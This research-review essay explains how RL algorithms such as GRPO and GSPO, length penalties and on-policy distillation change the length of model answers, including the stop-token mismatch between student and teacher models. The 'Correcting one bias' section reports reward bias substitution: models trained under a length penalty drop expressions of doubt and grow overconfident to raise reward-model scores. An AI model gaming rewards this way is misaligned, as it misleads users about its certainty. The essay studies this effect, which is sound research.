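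The effect is reversed for right answers. Each token of a 100-token right answer is reinforced four times as strongly as each token of a 400-token one, so the model learns to favour short right answers. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the two effects partly offset each other. The net effect on average length depends on the lengths of the right and wrong answers and on which updates the algorithm discards.

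*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this bias and proposes a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It replaces nᵢ with a constant, such as the maximum response length, so the penalty per token in a wrong answer no longer shrinks as the answer gets longer. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

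They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths with both standard GRPO and the corrected version. At first, responses grew along with the reward under both. With standard GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, which the correction largely prevented. On the test problems, wrong responses were substantially shorter with the correction, and accuracy was similar.

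The same division can occur without GRPO. The PPO formula doesn't include it, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so dividing by length is harmless. A developer could therefore introduce a length bias even when using an algorithm whose formula has none.

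The GRPO formula in the paper by Li and colleagues does not divide by length. If their code matches the formula, the reward alone explains why Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length. But the mismatch between formula and code in the PPO programs is a good reason not to assume that their code matches.

### When the same division shortens responses

Dividing by length can also make responses shorter, and this may be the larger effect. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the division usually matters little in GRPO, because right and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update. They found a much stronger effect in GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), a later algorithm that also divides by length.

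GRPO and GSPO both stop learning from text whose probability has already changed beyond a set limit. GRPO applies the limit to single tokens, whereas GSPO applies it to whole responses and so discards far more text. With commonly used limits, GSPO discards more wrong responses than right ones. The right responses then dominate the update, and among right responses, dividing by length makes the model favour shorter ones.

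When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to answer questions about images, GRPO lengthened its responses and GSPO shortened them, with all other settings the same. A corrected version of GSPO multiplies the loss for each response by the response's length, which cancels the division by length. The table shows the results for two text models.

| Model | Measure | GSPO | Corrected GSPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
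| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Average tokens | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Average score on four maths tests | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Average tokens | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Score on AIME 2024 | 76.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Score on AIME 2025 | 59.2 | 76.3 |

Removing a length bias therefore made responses 50% to 60% longer here, whereas Dr. GRPO made wrong responses shorter. The training questions also affected length. GSPO shortened the image model's responses when the researchers trained it on one set of questions, but lengthened them when they added a set of harder maths problems. They attribute the increase to the more complex reasoning those problems require.

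### Useful reasoning or wasted text

Many researchers see growing responses as a sign that a model is learning to reason. The corrected GSPO results support this view because longer responses came with higher scores. Responses also grew while the reward was rising under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length, so that division can't explain all of the growth. Cutting reasoning too far lowers scores. In the maths experiments by Li and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with standard GRPO scored 41.0% on AIME 2024 with 12,885 tokens per response. A version that learned to stay within about 4,000 tokens scored 32.5%.

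But many of the tokens in the same experiments were unnecessary. With the rescaled reward, the small model scored 44.0% using 8,760 tokens. Standard GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average response length on MATH500, a set of easier problems, from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens and left accuracy at 92.1%. The rescaled reward brought accuracy to 94.0% with 1,764 tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that long responses spread the reward over many unimportant tokens, which makes it harder for the model to learn which steps mattered.

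I think both readings are partly right. Harder problems need more reasoning, and training can teach a model to do more of it, but a reward for correct answers doesn't discourage steps that don't help. Training doesn't always lengthen answers, even without a penalty on length. Standard GRPO shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on AIME 2024 from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens while improving its score.

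This debate is mostly about reasoning, which makes up a large part of these models' maths responses and isn't padding in the sense used here. The evidence about visible answers comes from the chat experiments, where a reward model scored the answers.

The division by length could still affect visible answers in chat training. An answer with a below-average score has a negative advantage, so each of its tokens gets a smaller penalty if the answer is long. A model could learn to give long answers when its answer is likely to score low. None of these experiments isolates this effect in chat, so its size is unknown.

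### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

If rewards favour length, the obvious remedy is to penalise long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using GRPO and the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four models at each of three values of λ.

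| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty made answers 17% shorter, but the model also became more confident and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Reinforcement learning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty seems to have caused both changes. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, because training shifts from exploiting one bias in the reward to exploiting another.

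A plausible explanation is that expressing doubt takes words. At λ = 8, the length penalty for a ten-token admission of uncertainty is 0.8 points. Fein and colleagues found that adding an expression of uncertainty to a correct answer made reward models about 23 percentage points less likely, on average, to prefer it to a wrong one. A model trained under a length penalty can therefore both reduce the penalty and raise its reward-model score by leaving out expressions of doubt.

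Lamparth and colleagues also show how this can happen in a simplified mathematical model. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as length and confidence, that follow a normal distribution in the original model's answers. If a developer removes a reward of one point per unit of length, the average of any other feature j changes by

−Cov(length, feature j) / β,

where the covariance is taken over the original model's answers and β is the weight of the KL penalty. For example, if the original model's longer answers contain more expressions of doubt, removing the reward for length also reduces doubt. The developer didn't change the reward for doubt at all.

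The outcome therefore depends on the model being trained as well as on the reward. The researchers prove that no test of a reward model on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their proof, the same correction to the same reward gives identical test results for four different starting models, but training then improves one model's answers without side effects, improves another's while shifting a second bias, and makes the other two worse.

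They also tested a published correction, which lowered the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across a pool of answers to many prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so this is the bias that would affect training.

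None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such side effects. The same is true of the rescaled reward, whose benchmark scores are encouraging but don't measure whether the model became more confident or more inclined to agree with users. A developer who removes padding should check what else has changed, since the removed text may have included useful warnings.

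### Length-controlled evaluation

If judges favour long answers, a model can appear to improve just by writing more. Length-controlled evaluation is meant to remove this advantage by estimating how models would compare if their answers were equally long.

The simplest way to tell how much of a gain in score comes from length is to group answers by length and compare the models within each group. Suppose that short answers score 1 and long ones score 2, whichever model wrote them. If 80% of the old model's answers are short and 80% of the new model's are long, the average score rises from 1.2 to 1.8. But the two models score the same within each group, so the whole gain comes from writing more long answers.

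Singhal and colleagues did this with groups 20 tokens wide. For the models trained with PPO, improvement within the groups accounted for only 2% of the gain in reward on general questions, 27% in dialogue and 53% on technical questions. These figures are rough because training changed length so much on general and technical questions that few groups contained many answers from both models. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share on general questions was 15%. Answers to technical questions were already close to the length limit before training, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

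Another method uses statistics to estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which Li and colleagues cite, does this. This adjustment would explain why Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 under standard GRPO, although its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose by 19 points. With the adjustment, a 1,993-token answer has to be much better than a 737-token one to score higher.

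A length-controlled score isn't enough to identify padding. Extra text sometimes improves an answer, and the adjustment may discount that benefit along with the filler. Lamparth and colleagues point out that such scores also don't show changes in other features, such as confidence. To find padding, a researcher needs the average length as well as the score, and ideally a shorter set of answers that does just as well. The rescaled reward provided such a set for Qwen3-8B.

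### Attributing a change in length

If a company releases a model with a new watermark and its answers are 50% longer than the previous model's, ordinary reinforcement learning could easily account for the increase. Reinforcement learning made answers 2.3 times as long in the 2023 experiment on general questions and 2.0 times as long for Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard-Auto. TextSeal's distortion-free watermark hardly changed the length of visible answers.

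Companies often change the reward model, the training prompts and the algorithm between versions, and any of these changes can affect the length of answers. Outsiders rarely know the details. If a company also rewarded its model for a high score from a watermark detector, they might not be able to distinguish that reward's effect on length from the effects of the other changes.

The same problem arises if answers stay the same length or get shorter. In the image model, the choice between GRPO and GSPO was enough to reverse the trend, and so was changing the training questions. A developer who penalised length while introducing a watermark could cancel out an increase caused by the watermark, leaving the average length unchanged.

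## Why do answers run on when a student trains on its own samples?

In on-policy distillation, answers run on when training makes the student less likely to stop, because it then writes longer responses and trains on those next. In the best-explained case, the student and teacher end their responses with different stop tokens, so the student learns not to use its own. None of these experiments uses a watermark, but they are probably the closest published parallel to a watermark making a model ramble.

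### How the loop works

Developers use on-policy distillation to pass skills from a strong model to a weaker one. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) names GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 as major models whose developers have adopted it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the method to a chess teacher grading each of a pupil's own moves.

The version in most of the experiments below has five steps.

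1. The student writes a complete response (a rollout), usually by plain sampling.
2. The teacher computes its own probability for each token the student chose.
3. Each token gets a score, A = log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.
5. The updated student writes the next batch of responses.

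If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the score is −0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.25 and +0.41 when the teacher gives it 0.75.

The fifth step completes the loop. If an update makes the student slightly less likely to stop, the next batch contains longer responses, and more of the next update comes from text the student would not have written before. Some programs also average the loss over all tokens in a batch, so a 7,000-token response counts ten times as much as a 700-token one. A response that reaches the length limit contains no stop token, so training on it cannot reward stopping.

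### Sudden growth and repetition

In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) found that this growth can be abrupt. They trained Qwen2.5-Math students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems, using 7-billion-parameter reasoning models as teachers. At first, accuracy rose, and about half of the smaller student's rollouts and a quarter of the larger one's reached the length limit. Then, within about 30 training steps, almost all of both students' rollouts did.

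The new text was mostly repetitive. Luo and colleagues counted a rollout as repetitive if a standard compression program could shrink its last 10,000 characters more than tenfold. The share of repetitive rollouts rose from almost zero to between 30% and 60%. Accuracy on test problems fell sharply at nearly the same training step.

They trace the problem to the score. Once a phrase has appeared many times, the student might give its next word a probability of 0.90 and the teacher 0.99, so the word scores +0.10. The score measures how well a word fits the text so far, and another repetition fits repetitive text very well. Repeated tokens scored higher than other tokens throughout training, but at first they were too rare to matter. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average scores were four to nine times as large as those of other tokens. Each update then encouraged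 more repetition, so the next batch contained more of it.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds a related weakness in averaging the score over a response. A student can raise the average without getting more answers right, either by writing very long responses or by settling into very short ones.

To stabilise training, Luo and colleagues mixed complete, correct solutions into every batch and added a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the student before training. With both changes, the smaller student's average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 28.9% under standard on-policy distillation to 36.1%. The larger student gained 3.8 percentage points.

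Some of that gain may have come from the extra solutions, since ordinary fine-tuning on such solutions had already brought the smaller student to 31.9%. The rollouts are better evidence that the method prevents run-on text. With one teacher, truncation and repetition stayed flat throughout training, and with another they rose slightly near the end. But because the method changes two things at once, its success doesn't confirm that high scores for repetition started the collapse.

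### When the stop tokens disagree

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, found a cause of run-on answers that can act before any repetition begins. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, usually ends with a token that marks the end of a document, while a model trained for conversation usually ends with one that marks the end of its turn. If a base model learns from a conversational teacher, both can place the end of an answer at the same point but mark it with different tokens.

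Suppose an answer is complete and both models would stop with a probability of about 0.8. The last column below gives the average push that training applies to each token's logit. The push is the student's probability for the token times the difference between the token's score and the average score of −5.3.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score if chosen | Average push |
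| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of document | 0.8 | 0.001 | −6.7 | −1.07 |
| End of turn | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.799 | +25.1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| More text | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | +1.07 |

The student almost never samples the end-of-turn token, so training almost never applies the very large positive score that would teach the student to use it. Training instead moves probability from the end-of-document token to more text, even though the teacher is no more likely to continue than the student was.

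If the student remained unable to sample the end-of-turn token, the probabilities of the other two options would settle at the teacher's ratio of 1 to 200, so the student would stop with a probability of about 0.005. In the simplified model where this probability is the same at every sentence end, the average answer would grow from 1.25 sentences to about 200.

Yang and colleagues observed this collapse when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The student's probability for its own stop token, measured at the end of each rollout, fell from about 0.8 to near zero. Its probability for the teacher's stop token was around 10⁻¹¹. The experiment ran for 200 steps, with 64 rollouts per step and at most 7,168 tokens per rollout. Even if every rollout had reached that limit and the probability had been this high at every position, the chance of sampling the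 teacher's stop token even once would have been about 1 in 1,000.

They then compared four remedies.

| Change | Did it prevent the growth? |
| --- | --- |
| End the response when the student writes either stop token | No |
| Count all of the teacher's stopping probability towards the student's usual stop token | Yes |
| Add up each model's stopping probabilities and score stopping as a single action | Yes |
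| Make the second change, and also forbid the student from using any other stop token | Yes |

The first remedy changes only the point at which the program stops generating. It had almost no effect, since the student hardly ever wrote the additional stop token and still got a negative score for its usual one. The other three correct the score, and all kept response length much closer to the teacher's. Because the runs were otherwise the same, this is strong evidence that the mismatch caused most of the growth.

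The problem also appeared with Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. With Gemma, developers couldn't find the problem by checking the settings, because the student and teacher list the same two stop tokens and differ only in which one they have learned to use. Scoring stopping as a single action made responses substantially shorter in both families, although Llama's responses remained clearly longer than its teacher's.

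In three printed examples, the student reached the correct answer after 462 to 1,094 tokens but kept writing until the 8,192-token limit, so between 87% and 94% of each response was redundant. One response repeated a "Final Answer" heading and the answer 704 times.

A developer who looks only at accuracy could miss the added length, because accuracy sometimes improved even when answers grew much longer. Some of the tests graded the last boxed answer, so repeating a correct answer didn't lower the score. Another test looked for the answer in the last 300 characters, which made it more sensitive to run-on text.

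### Growth after the stop tokens match

The mismatch isn't the only cause. Yang and colleagues also trained K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model with released versions from several stages of its training. The earliest version usually ended with a different stop token from the final one, but it already gave the final version's token enough probability to sample it sometimes. With the final version as its teacher, it learned to use that token. But later in the 400-step run, its probability of stopping collapsed, and almost every rollout reached the length limit. This also happened when stopping counted as a single action.

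Scoring tokens one at a time may contribute to run-on answers. If the student continues, it may reach text where it disagrees with the teacher, but the score for continuing doesn't include that later disagreement. Let p be the probability of stopping and C the average disagreement still to come, taken over both stopping and continuing, with stopping counted as zero. Yang and colleagues prove that the push towards stopping is too small by p × C, compared with training that takes the whole response into account. If p is 0.2 and C is 3, the push is too small by 0.6.

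Answers don't have to get longer as a result, because the teacher may still give stopping a high enough probability. The missing push also shrinks as the student comes to resemble the teacher. That could explain why answers in the corrected runs with Llama and Gemma first got longer and then shorter, but Yang and colleagues don't explain the late collapse in K2-Horizon.

*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) reports similar trouble in self-distillation, where the teacher has extra information about the problem. The gap between the student's and teacher's stopping probabilities widened during training. Some responses stopped too early, while others repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit. Different stop-token conventions probably didn't cause this, since self-distillation uses one model as both student and teacher.

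### Fresh and frozen rollouts

If the loop causes the growth, breaking it should keep responses short. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) broke the loop in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* by sampling all the rollouts from the student before training and reusing them throughout. The scores on this fixed text still changed as the student learned. They compared this method with ordinary on-policy distillation for 17 student-teacher pairs.

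They tracked rollout length for 16 of the pairs. In 15, the fresh rollouts were between 7% and 113% longer than the frozen ones by the end. In the other pair, the fresh rollouts got shorter. In several pairs where the student and teacher initially gave high probability to quite different tokens, the fresh rollouts grew longer than the teacher's own responses, so copying a wordy teacher can't fully explain the increase.

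Much of the new text was self-correction. For one equation, the frozen rollout reached the right answer in 2,228 tokens and used words such as "wait", "but" and "no" 10 times. A rollout from a later stage of ordinary training reached the same answer in 9,016 tokens and used such words 117 times. This count is only a rough measure of self-correction, since "but" and "no" often have other uses.

Frozen training also gave higher accuracy for 14 of the 17 pairs. The length comparison is much less informative than it looks, because frozen rollouts can't get longer, whatever happens to the student. It shows that resampling lets longer text into the training data, but not that a student trained on frozen rollouts will give short answers.

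*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) measured students' answers after training and found the opposite pattern. Both methods used Qwen3-0.6B as the student, the same 48 problems, and the same number of training steps. Test answers could be up to about 32,000 tokens long.

| Teacher | Average test length, fresh rollouts | Average test length, frozen rollouts | Accuracy gain from freezing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
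| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 12,011 | 21,736 | 4.4 points |
| JustRL-1.5B | 14,152 | 24,359 | 2.1 points |

The students trained on frozen rollouts wrote 70% to 80% more, although the untrained student's responses to the training problems averaged 759 tokens. In a related test with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, roughly half of the responses from students trained on frozen rollouts reached the limit without giving an answer. Most responses from students trained on fresh rollouts ended before the limit.

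One possible reason is that frozen rollouts never contain the long passages that the trained student later writes, so the teacher never corrects when the student stops in them. Some of the extra length was useful, as accuracy was higher when the limit allowed it. These results show that resampling isn't necessary for length growth, since a teacher's token-by-token scores can lengthen answers without it. Resampling can still amplify the growth, as the rise beyond the teacher's length suggests.

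### Masking, penalties and early stopping

He and colleagues used a teacher, SU-01, that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens on hard olympiad problems, far longer than their students could. They tried to prevent length growth by not scoring the token that ends the reasoning or the token that ends the response. This made training more stable, but the share of truncated responses still rose sharply later on.

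Masking can't fully protect the stop token. If training makes "Wait" or "Alternatively" more likely at the end of an answer, stopping still becomes less likely. A green-list watermark can likewise make stopping less likely even when it leaves the stop token's logit alone.

A penalty for moving away from the initial student worked better. For one student, Intern-S2-Preview, it reduced truncation to almost zero, and the score on a test of written proofs rose from 21.7 to 38.5 with the penalty alone and to 44.5 with the mask added. But the penalty may not work everywhere. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that a penalty of the same nominal strength had no visible effect in training that compared the models' full probability distributions. Masking the final stop token wasn't enough there either.

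Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, trained the student only on the first tokens of each response. They argue that the teacher's scores become less useful as the student's text gets longer, because the teacher increasingly continues the student's approach instead of correcting it. Their teacher normally solved 65.3% of a set of maths problems, but 62.7% when it had to continue from the student's first 100 tokens. When it continued from the first 300, it solved 51.8%, about as many as the student solved alone.

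Cutting rollouts off after 50 to 200 tokens gave stable results for a student and teacher from successive Qwen generations, and every cutoff in that range beat training on full rollouts. With a Gemma student and a Qwen teacher, training was stable at 50 tokens but not at 100, so a cutoff that works for one pair may not work for another.

Response length depended heavily on how much of each rollout the student trained on. The untrained Qwen student averaged about 990 tokens per response and the teacher about 1,210. Training on full rollouts raised the student's average to 1,480, while training on only the first 100 tokens lowered it to 460. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the student trained on 100 tokens kept its own concise style, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it wrote less than half as much as it had before training.

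A fixed cutoff also removes almost every stop token from training, so how the student ends its answers depends on what it already knew and on side effects of training on the earlier tokens. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?*, avoid this with random cutoffs. For example, if a token has a one-in-four chance of being kept, they count it four times when it is kept. Late tokens, including stop tokens, then have the same total influence on average as in full rollouts. This method generated 25% to 48% fewer tokens with similar accuracy.

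### How far the comparison with watermarks goes

The stop-token disagreement resembles a watermark in that a small technical detail lowered the probability of a single token, and training turned this into much longer text. It is not a decoding rule, though. Yang and colleagues sampled their rollouts at temperature 1 without truncation, and changing the program's stopping rule didn't help.

A watermark could affect this kind of training through the student's sampling or the teacher's probabilities. If it affects only the student's sampling, it changes which tokens the teacher scores. But a token's score is zero once the student and teacher give it the same probability, so the watermark wouldn't keep moving the student away from the teacher. This differs from fine-tuning on watermarked text, where the student learns to copy whatever the sampling rule produced.

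A watermark in the teacher's probabilities would resemble the stop-token disagreement more closely. If a green-list watermark put the stop token on the red list, the teacher would give it too little probability, and the student would learn to stop less often. This shouldn't happen on average with a distortion-free watermark, or if the developer takes the teacher's probabilities before applying the watermark, as developers usually do. None of the experiments here tests either route.

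There is some evidence that how a developer samples rollouts can affect the length of the trained model's responses. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes drawing rollouts from a mixed distribution instead of the student's own. The resulting models were more accurate and wrote shorter responses, mainly because they repeated themselves less after giving the answer. This was a deliberate and fairly large change to the sampling, unlike a distortion-free watermark.

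The run-on text also differs from most of what users call padding. These experiments trained students mainly on maths, and much of the added length was repetition or self-correction in the working, which users may never see. Yang and colleagues, however, ran their Qwen3 teacher without a separate reasoning stage, so a user of the student would have seen the repeated answers. These are padding, but a heading repeated hundreds of times looks like a malfunction. More typical padding, such as an unrequested comparison or a needless closing summary, is more like the extra text in the chat experiments with reward models.
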